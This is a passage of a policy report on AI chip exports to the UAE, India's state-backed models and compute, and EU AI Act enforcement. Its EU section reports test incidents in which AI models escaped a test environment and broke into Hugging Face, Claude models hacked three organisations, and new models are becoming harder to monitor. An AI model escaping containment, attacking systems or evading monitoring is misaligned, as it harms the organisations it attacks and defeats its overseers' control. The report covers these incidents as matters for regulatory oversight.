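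| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless the department adds them to the list | No, unless the department adds them to the list | Does not apply |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them.

Emirati ministries and armed forces can buy advanced chips without a licence, and their approval has no end date. These terms, shown in the first row of the table, are more generous than G42's but have attracted less attention. G42's exemption lasts only 270 days, and other state-owned companies still need a licence. Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, but its statement that state-backed companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips is too broad.

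The November licences came with security and reporting duties, but the July rule imposes none for chips that approved recipients buy without a licence. It doesn't limit how many chips they can buy, require reports about who uses them or restrict the models trained on them. The rule's record-keeping conditions apply to goods shipped under Strategic Trade Authorization.

Some general limits remain. All end users must be on the approved list, so G42 cannot pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company. Separate American controls on dangerous uses and users also still apply, including the military intelligence control that the Commerce Department invoked against Anthropic in June. The department keeps an export control officer in the Emirates to watch for smuggling.

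### What Washington can still take back

G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. The department writes in its explanation of the rule that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. It does not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis points out, and the regulation itself contains no test for it. A sale to American shareholders might therefore not be enough without a further notice from the department.

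G42 appears to be taking the deadline seriously. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined to comment. It already has American investors, including Microsoft, but a majority sale would put the Emirates' leading AI company under American control so that it could keep its chips. That would be a strange outcome for a country seeking technological power.

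The other exemptions have no end date but are not secure either, and only the chips that have already arrived are fairly safe. The department issued the July rule without public consultation or a waiting period, as export control law allows, and could reverse it in the same way. It could also send a single supplier an "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received. The rule also does not give anyone in the Emirates a right to use American models.

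Politics in Washington adds to the uncertainty. Four days before President Trump took office, entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that he and his sons had launched. The Senate Democrats' report suggests that the purchase may have bought favourable policy, including the chip approvals. Helberg rejected this in Congress, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct. Even if the purchase had no influence, a later administration or Congress could cite it as a reason to reopen the arrangement.

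### Stargate UAE

The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus is called Stargate UAE and will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Construction began in 2025.

Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and is now commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported the completion on 8 December. The original plan was to have this capacity running in 2026, which leaves very little time.

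Just Security estimates that 35,000 Blackwell chips need about 100 megawatts. At that rate the first two buildings could hold some 70,000 chips, twice as many as G42's November licence covered. If they matched the computing power per megawatt of Colossus 2, the record-holding site in Tennessee, they would provide about 230,000 H100-equivalents. The American-backed project could therefore soon have a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2 and nearly three times that of Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest data centres.

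At the same rate, the full 5 gigawatts would take about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of imports at the level in the draft agreement. Electricity could become a limit before then. At full capacity, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, so G42 will be closer to a landlord there than to an AI developer, and will not necessarily decide how the site is used. The Emirates gains income, experience and an argument for American protection, but less control than the size of the site suggests.

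Emirati money is tying the two sides together in other ways. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A large shareholding gives OpenAI a reason to argue in Washington for Gulf access to the best models, though it doesn't guarantee that access.

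### The Gulf's own models

The Emirates also trains models. The best known are the Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre that the Abu Dhabi government funds. Falcon 180B was one of the largest open-weight models when it came out in 2023. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same year, took about five times as many. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models that are cheap to run, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has 34 billion parameters.

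The K2 models come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and are unrelated to the Chinese Kimi K2. The university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model, in September 2025. Its developers reported mathematics scores that rivalled those of much larger systems. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some test problems had appeared in the training data and that the comparisons favoured K2 Think. The model was a modified version of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In January 2026 the university released a second version built on its own 70-billion-parameter model instead.

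In Saudi Arabia, Humain offers ALLaM, an Arabic-language model that began at the government's data and AI authority. None of these models is at the frontier, and the shortage of chips only partly explains why they lag. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the Emirates' AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States. The models are still useful for Arabic and for training local researchers, and they give the Gulf states a modest fallback if Washington cuts off access again.

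### What the Iran war did to the bargain

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region had not fully recovered in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

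In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. Being near American forces has helped make the area a target in this war, though it may once have looked like protection.

Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates was quietly revising the 5-gigawatt project. The first phase will continue with added protection. The rest will probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned.

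Spreading the computers out would make a single attack less damaging but would cost more. It could also make the computers harder for outsiders to count.

War has already weakened the Gulf's main commercial advantage, which was speed. Before the war, the Emirates took an average of 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than the United States, according to a model that two Just Security writers published. They then assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the investment, or $150 million a year for a $30 billion project. Under those assumptions, returns in the Emirates fall below those in the United States. The writers consider the assumptions fairly conservative, and the assumptions leave out the risk that customers stay away.

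Although the war made Emirati data centres harder to insure, it also made American chips easier for the Emirates to buy, which money alone might not have done. Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting began, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by TNW. In the July rule, the US government credits the Emirates with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

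### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia started on almost equal terms with the Emirates. Humain's licence of November 2025 covered as many chips as G42's. But the July rule covers only the Emirates, so Humain still needs licences, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to them. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the Emirates over them. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as the template.

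Saudi plans have also been vaguer. Humain's executives gave few specifics about their building programme on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026, and some listeners mocked them online. Even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to stress applications over training new models. The oil company Aramco, for instance, is working with IBM on industrial AI. This approach makes sense if good models are cheap, and it needs far fewer chips than Humain once advertised. Saudi Arabia has a larger population to employ and a better supply of locally educated specialists than the Emirates, so it may lose less by giving up on frontier models.

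Qatar has relied more on its money. Its sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and in December 2025 it set up an AI company, Qai, which plans $20 billion of infrastructure with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Qatar and the Emirates both joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in January 2026. But Qatar has nothing like G42's licence-free status or Stargate UAE, so it has less to lose if Washington changes its mind.

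### The hedge that remains

The Gulf states have mostly stopped hedging on advanced chips, where China has little to sell them. Other Chinese technology remains common in the region. Huawei equipment is part of the Emirates' mobile networks, and American unease about it helped stall a sale of F-35 fighter jets in 2021. Alibaba runs cloud data centres in Dubai and operates in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture, and Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023. Aramco announced in 2025 that it was running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in its own data centre.

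Reuters says the Emirates promised to cut AI ties with China. Just Security found no visible new concession on China or Russia in return for the July rule. Chinese companies can thus still supply telecoms, ordinary cloud services and free models, at least to buyers other than G42. These services are an easy hedge against an American cut-off. They would keep offices and translation tools running, but they couldn't replace the chips in Abu Dhabi.

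The Gulf is also looking beyond the two leaders. MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris that the French AI company Mistral anchors, and Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm. In July 2026 G42 joined an alliance for open models that Nvidia had started. "Frontier open models are essential," said Peng Xiao (Combs 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). The move looks like insurance against another ban like the Anthropic one weeks earlier, although G42 also has a commercial interest in pleasing Nvidia, its chip supplier.

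### Diversion, oversight and American leverage

American critics fear that chips in the Gulf will help China. Smugglers could ship them to China, but a Chinese company could more easily rent them over the internet. The November licences let Washington forbid this, but Just Security warns that limits on Chinese remote access disappeared along with the licence requirement. The July rule requires all end users to be approved, but it is doubtful whether someone who rents computing time counts as one, since the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

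The May 2025 framework still commits both governments to checking customers, and G42 says its security is of the highest standard. These promises are harder to enforce than a licence, because an exporter who breaks licence conditions commits an offence, whereas a broken promise between governments leads to a diplomatic dispute.

Somebody could also train a dangerous model in the Gulf with little supervision. The July rule would not stop G42 or an Emirati ministry from doing so, or require either to tell Washington. For now this would be difficult, because the first phase of Stargate UAE is far smaller than the biggest American sites, American companies will run it, and the Emirates lacks specialists. These obstacles will shrink if the campus grows as planned. American models stored there would also need protection from theft, and Just Security argues that the US government now has less visibility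 into the site and less legal authority to insist on that protection.

Supporters of the exports reply that hosting American chips ties the Gulf to American rules. G42's history supports them. To get chips, it gave up Huawei equipment, sold Chinese investments, accepted audits and agreed to let American officials check who was using its computers. Washington would have gained none of this by refusing to sell. Some also argue that the Gulf would otherwise buy from Huawei, but this is less persuasive while Huawei has so few advanced chips to export.

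The reply is weak because G42 made these concessions while it was waiting for permission. Washington has now given Emirati ministries permission with no end date and, as far as outsiders can tell, got no new security commitment in return. It still has leverage over G42 because of the April deadline. That deadline is awkward for investors, since a company can hardly plan several gigawatts of data centres around chips it may be unable to buy next year. But it is the most useful part of the July rule for oversight, because the Commerce Department could make renewal conditional on monitoring and limits on remote access.

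## How India combines home-built models with American and Chinese ones

India has belonged for years to the American export group that the Emirates joined in July 2026, so Indian companies can buy advanced chips without a deal like G42's. India has also avoided choosing a single source of AI models. The state helps start-ups train their own models, many businesses rely on American ones, and anyone may download Chinese ones. Officials promote the home-built models most, but the government has spent little on them.

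### The IndiaAI Mission

In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time). The money is for shared computing, Indian models, datasets, skills training, start-up finance and safety tools.

By early 2026 the Mission had signed up about 38,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). Private cloud companies, not the government, own the chips and bid to offer the lowest hourly price. The Mission pays about 40% of the bill when an approved start-up, researcher or public body uses them. If each GPU matched an Nvidia H100, together they would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site and about 3% of Colossus 2's.

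The IT committee of the Parliament of India published the Mission's accounts in March 2026.

| Financial year (April to March) | Requested (₹ crore) | First budget (₹ crore) | Revised budget (₹ crore) | Spent (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December |
| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Not yet set | Not yet known |

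The Mission had spent ₹276 crore by the end of 2025, less than 3% of its budget, when over a third of its five-year term had passed. The agency that runs it had received ₹401 crore by 9 February 2026, according to the website veda.ng's analysis of a parliamentary answer. Business Standard (2026) reported that the finance ministry halved the funding request for 2026–27 because of the low spending.

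These figures partly reflect the Mission's design. Private companies paid for the chips, and the government owes money only when somebody uses them. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs and the Mission had assigned 12,638 to users, but only 7,418 were in use, according to an official letter reported in the Economic Times and cited by Veda.ng.

By August 2026 the Mission had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million GPU hours of subsidised computing, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,000 GPUs busy for about ten days. The total probably excludes the largest model developers, since one of them, Sarvam AI, was allocated about 18 million hours.

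"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government has therefore agreed to let the cloud companies sell computing time abroad at commercial rates. In its latest bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it also plans to buy five years of computing time in advance and hand it out as applicants come forward, so the state would bear the loss if the chips stood idle. At the average winning price in earlier rounds, ₹115 per GPU per hour, running all 10,000 continuously for five years would cost about ₹5,000 crore, or half the Mission's original budget.

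The Mission has added developers faster than it has spent money. It was supporting 12 teams in February and had chosen 20 proposals by August, eight of them for small language models. The results so far include chatbots, speech models and video models. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported the newest release, in late November.

### Sarvam's 30B and 105B models

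Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The Mission had given it six months' use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a government publication, puts the support at ₹246.72 crore, but this looks like the whole computing bill. Press reports cited by veda.ng put the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, 40% of that sum, and say it may convert into a government stake of 1% to 2%. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in November that the subsidy went to the cloud providers and that the government paid Sarvam nothing directly.

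Sarvam trained both models from scratch, whereas the first version of the Emirati K2 Think was a modified Chinese model. According to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, its own staff handled every stage. They trained the larger model on 12 trillion tokens and the smaller on 16 trillion, then refined both with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Sarvam produced the answers in its worked examples itself but took some of the prompts from open datasets, so Kumar slightly overstated the case when he said at the launch that there was "no data dependency", as reported in Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026).

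The larger model uses only about 10.3 billion of its 105 billion parameters for each token, so training and running it takes relatively little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its main training run took about 7 × 10^23 operations. That is a fifth of what Falcon 180B needed and less than 4% of the estimate for GPT-4. At 30% of their peak speed, 4,096 H100s could do this in about a week. Sarvam presumably needed much of the six months for experiments, the smaller model and reinforcement learning, but the same chips could have trained a considerably larger model. In July 2026 the company announced plans for a model with over a trillion parameters.

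Sarvam compared the 105B model with open-weight models of similar size. GPT-OSS is American, and GLM and Qwen are Chinese. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 | 72.3 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 34.5 |
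| Customer-service tasks using tools (Tau2) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.2 | 55.0 |

This is a good result for a first large model from a small company, though all three rivals date from mid-2025. Sarvam released an update in November 2026, and *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, by Kanchwala, compares it with the cheapest current models from American laboratories. On eight tests of conversational agents, the update's average score is 73.9. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is almost level with it at 74.0, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is well behind at 66.3. Sarvam charges ₹25 (about $0.26) per million tokens of output, compared with $0.85 for the Google model. Sarvam has therefore caught up with the budget end of the market, but the largest Chinese open-weight models and American models like Fable 5 are much more capable.

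Sarvam's 105B model is strongest in Indian languages. Sarvam translated 110 English prompts into 22 languages and had Google's Gemini 3 compare the model's answers with those of other models. Sarvam's model won about 90% of the comparisons. Because the prompts were first written in English, the test may miss much of what people ask in Tamil or Odia. Sarvam's software also splits words in Indian languages into fewer tokens than other open models do, which makes each answer cheaper and faster to produce.

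Whether the models are sovereign depends on their intended use. Sarvam trained them in India and published the parameters under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. A compressed version of the November update runs on one Nvidia workstation card. No foreign government can easily stop an Indian ministry from running the model, so it meets the usual definition of a sovereign model.

Building the next model may still depend on American technology. Sarvam used Nvidia's training software as well as its chips, and Kanchwala reported in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor* that Nvidia became a shareholder in August 2026. Analysts interviewed by Business Today thought Washington was unlikely to disable chips already in India, although one would not entirely rule out restrictions through software. They worried more about access to future chips, updates and technical support.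 One of them, Sanchit Vir Gogia, warned that a team that has built everything around Nvidia's software can replace it only slowly and at high cost.

### Why investors avoid the frontier

Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion, including $150 million from the Indian IT company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Das (2026) found in *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* that start-ups building AI for Indian languages had raised $399 million that year by late October, of which Sarvam received $345 million. The $399 million is about 0.14% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

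Kiran Gajendra, a network engineer, explains this caution in ThePrint's *India has built a sovereign AI model. Almost everything underneath is rented* (2026). An Indian frontier model would have to compete with the free versions of American chatbots and with Chinese open-weight models that are free to download. India's market is open to American rivals, whereas China's laboratories developed in a home market largely closed to them.

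The money would be hard to recover. By a rough calculation, a company that spent $1 billion on a model and charged Sarvam's current price for output would have to sell about 3,800 trillion tokens to break even, or some 2.6 million for every person in India, even if running the model cost nothing. It could charge more only if customers valued its model above the free ones. They might pay extra for better Hindi or for data that stays in the country, but a much smaller model can offer both.

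Other companies have drawn the same conclusion. Krutrim, founded by the head of the taxi company Ola, gave up building large models and now sells cloud computing. Sarvam itself hosts other developers' open-weight models on GPUs it obtained without state help. Critics complained that this departs from Sarvam's founding purpose. Kumar replied that many Indian businesses need quick responses and data that stays in India, and that the hosting service provides both, regardless of who made the model.

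As a remedy, Gajendra suggests that the government become a large customer for Indian AI. He would set a firm end date, because decades of protection before 1991 left India with outdated cars and telephones. Government purchasing seems sensible for language services, which ministries need anyway. It would do little for an attempt to build a frontier model, because even after paying for the model, the government would have to persuade its own staff to use it when better ones were free.

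Hemant Mohapatra of the investment firm Lightspeed argues that talent and access to computing power matter more than capital in building competitive models. A frontier developer needs a very large number of GPUs in one place, so the idle ones in the Mission's programme, which are modest in number and spread over many providers, would not be enough.

### What India argued about after June, and what it did

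India was Anthropic's second-largest market when the June 2026 order came, and just one day earlier Tata Consultancy Services had announced that it would train 50,000 employees to use Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes the debate that followed.

Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the IT company Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion) a year and ₹200,000 crore in credit guarantees for cloud infrastructure, hardware and semiconductors. The fund would be 50 times the Mission's 2026–27 budget. The Mission has struggled to spend a small fraction of that amount, so India would first need projects that could use the money. Even $5 billion a year is well below what the largest American companies spend.

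Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, preferred smaller and open-weight models, including Chinese ones, to American models that Washington can switch off. This approach would cost far less and could begin at once. It also fits some earlier government practice. In January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers. India had banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps in 2020, partly over fears about users' data, but an open-weight model running on an Indian server need not send anything to China. Also in January 2025, the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices.

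Others wanted to secure access to American models. The Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in Delhi, proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" through which India would get the best models under agreed security conditions. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) notes that this was only a proposal, and that India was already seeking access to Mythos in May. A corridor would help most with cyber defence, where open-weight models are the weakest substitute for American ones. But the US government could close it, so India would still need a fallback.

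The government has done a little of all three. It obtained an American assurance against abrupt cut-offs, tested critical software with other companies' frontier models, and supported more Indian developers. None of its measures for AI models is nearly as large as Pai's fund.

In July the cabinet approved ₹127,000 crore for the second phase of its semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). This is about 12 times the Mission's entire budget. The February budget already contained money for the programme, so the approval was hardly a response to the June order. India's chip industry has concentrated on assembly and packaging, so the new money is unlikely to produce replacements for Nvidia's chips for many years.

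Vaishnaw's ambitions for AI are mostly about using it. In Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*, he spoke of farming, healthcare and education, and said the government was finalising a plan for an Indian GPU. In October he promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper had still not appeared by early December, and that the ministry cited developments in advanced models as the reason.

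### The New Delhi summit

India had set out its diplomatic position four months before the order, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit was the fourth in an international series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. According to the Asia Group (2026), an American consultancy, 89 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, China and the EU. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris.

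The United States could easily sign this one because it was voluntary. It included a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which commits governments to widening affordable access to basic AI resources, and a collection of successful projects for others to copy. It also included a "Trusted AI Commons" for sharing technical tools, tests and good practice on safety. The Asia Group's summary mentions neither inspections nor limits on dangerous models.

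At the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers agreed to define risks so severe that they would not release a model that posed them. In New Delhi, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Sarvam and others instead promised to publish anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and cultures. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili may uncover safety failures that English tests miss, but neither New Delhi promise deals directly with catastrophic risk.

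India brokered wording that Washington and Beijing could both accept, but the text required neither of them to give anything up. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, used the summit to reject global governance of AI and promote American technology exports. There is little sign that India tried to go beyond agreeing on wording, either by carrying offers between the rivals or by winning concessions from them.

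At the summit, India joined the American-led Pax Silica group and agreed with Washington to explore joint data centres and access to processors. Officials spoke of investment commitments above $250 billion, including $110 billion over seven years from the Indian conglomerate Reliance. Foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres will pay no tax on that business until 2047. These steps, along with Narendra Modi's plea at the G7 in June, suggest that India is mainly seeking access. Its claim to speak for poorer countries helps it do so, and some of those countries may benefit too.

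### Hedge or habit

One reason to think India is hedging deliberately is that its foreign policy has long avoided dependence on one partner. The Asia Group interprets even India's entry into Pax Silica as hedging, because India has also made minerals deals outside Pax Silica. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, points to an agreement for the Emirates to finance a supercomputer in India that will use chips from the American company Cerebras and follow Indian data rules. Joshi sees such deals as a third way between full independence and reliance on either the United States or China.

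Gajendra compares AI with oil. Russia supplied about 2% of India's crude imports before 2022 and became the largest supplier within a year, when its oil was cheap. India cut its Russian imports after American sanctions in late 2025. It could do so because it buys crude from about 40 countries. But AI hardware has fewer suppliers, since one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and three make high-bandwidth memory.

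A hedge works only if its parts do not all fail together. The table shows how two kinds of American restriction would probably affect India's AI supply.

| Part of India's supply | Washington cuts off American models | Washington stops selling chips |
|---|---|---|
| American models in the cloud | India loses access within hours | Little immediate effect |
| Sarvam's and other Indian models | Keep running | Keep running, but successors become hard to train |
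| Chinese open-weight models on Indian servers | Keep running | Keep running, but India cannot add much capacity |
| Emirati-financed supercomputer | Little effect | India gets nothing if the chips have not arrived |

India is thus fairly well protected against another ban like the one in June, at least for ordinary work, but it has almost no protection against a long halt in chip sales. The Chinese models would not help much, because India would run them mainly on American chips.

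India's preference for several partners is probably deliberate, but the particular mix looks more like the result of separate decisions. The finance ministry halved the Mission's budget after slow spending, a decision with no obvious connection to the risk of an American cut-off. Cloud companies asked to sell their GPU time abroad because Indian demand was low. Businesses adopted Claude because it was good, and Chinese developers gave away their models for their own reasons.

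Gogia recommends that Indian organisations make AI systems easy to move between models, keep fallbacks for critical systems and secure the right to leave a supplier. At modest cost, these steps would make India's mix of models a more effective hedge against losing access to one of them. India already has most of the models it would need for this. Getting banks, hospitals and ministries to test the switch before they need it would be harder.

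## How the European Union uses rules, chip machines and public compute

The European Union depends on American AI about as heavily as India does, but it has more to bargain with. Foreign developers must obey its AI Act if they want European customers. The Dutch company ASML makes a machine that every factory for leading AI chips needs. EU governments also plan to subsidise data centres much larger than India's programme could fill. Of these three, only the AI Act has so far been used to obtain any evidence from the developers of frontier models.

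### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, about half the estimate for GPT-4. Falcon 180B and Sarvam's 105B model fall below that threshold, as do some strong Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list, but it must justify doing so.

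A developer whose model is above the threshold must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and protect it against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of such harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers must notify the Commission once they know they are building such a model, which may be months before its release.

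A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Meta has not, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not change these duties. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, to 2 December 2027. Where the AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay mostly helps companies that use AI or build products with it, and does little for developers of frontier models.

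### How far the AI Office can inspect a foreign model

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how these powers escalate. The office can first demand documents. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel raises an alarm, it can test the model itself and require access to it, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market.

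Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 of the Act sets the same 3% for companies that refuse to provide information or access, although Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% for them.

Before August, the Commission depended on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesman said that the powers taking effect in August would secure access "if needed".

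The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access to Mythos 5 in September. But ENISA is a customer that uses the model to look for flaws in European software, and its access does not give the AI Office the developer's internal test results or the right to probe the model's safeguards.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

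Two incidents in the summer gave the AI Office a harder case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before the public, according to officials quoted by Euronews. The office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report.

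The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December it was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

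The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code of practice partly supports this view, because its safety chapter, which both companies signed, calls for managing risk over a model's whole life, including development. But the code is voluntary and cannot override an exemption in the Act. If the exemption does cover the incidents, the AI Office can demand evidence about the models companies sell, but much less about what happens inside their laboratories, where a loss of control may well begin.

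### What limits the AI Act as leverage

The AI Office is small for this work. In July, it had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has requested 38 more staff. The Swiss-based group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Uuk summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on compute use and test results.

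Fines may also bring American retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office can still ask companies questions at little risk, but ordering a popular American model off the market would be a major diplomatic decision.

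American export controls could block an inspection. Most AI Office staff are neither US citizens nor US permanent residents, so an order like the one in June would bar Anthropic from giving them access. The company would have to break American law, break EU law or withdraw the model from Europe, and a withdrawal would leave the AI Office with little to enforce. Companies can also choose to keep models out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which can interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

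With Chinese open-weight models, the AI Office faces nearly the opposite problem.

| What the AI Office wants to do | American model that runs on the company's servers | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain internal documents | The company has large European sales to protect | The developer may earn little in Europe and have few assets there to fine |
| Test the model | Needs the company's cooperation | Can download the model and test it without asking |
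| Remove the model from the market | The company can stop serving Europeans within hours | The developer can stop offering it, but existing copies keep working |

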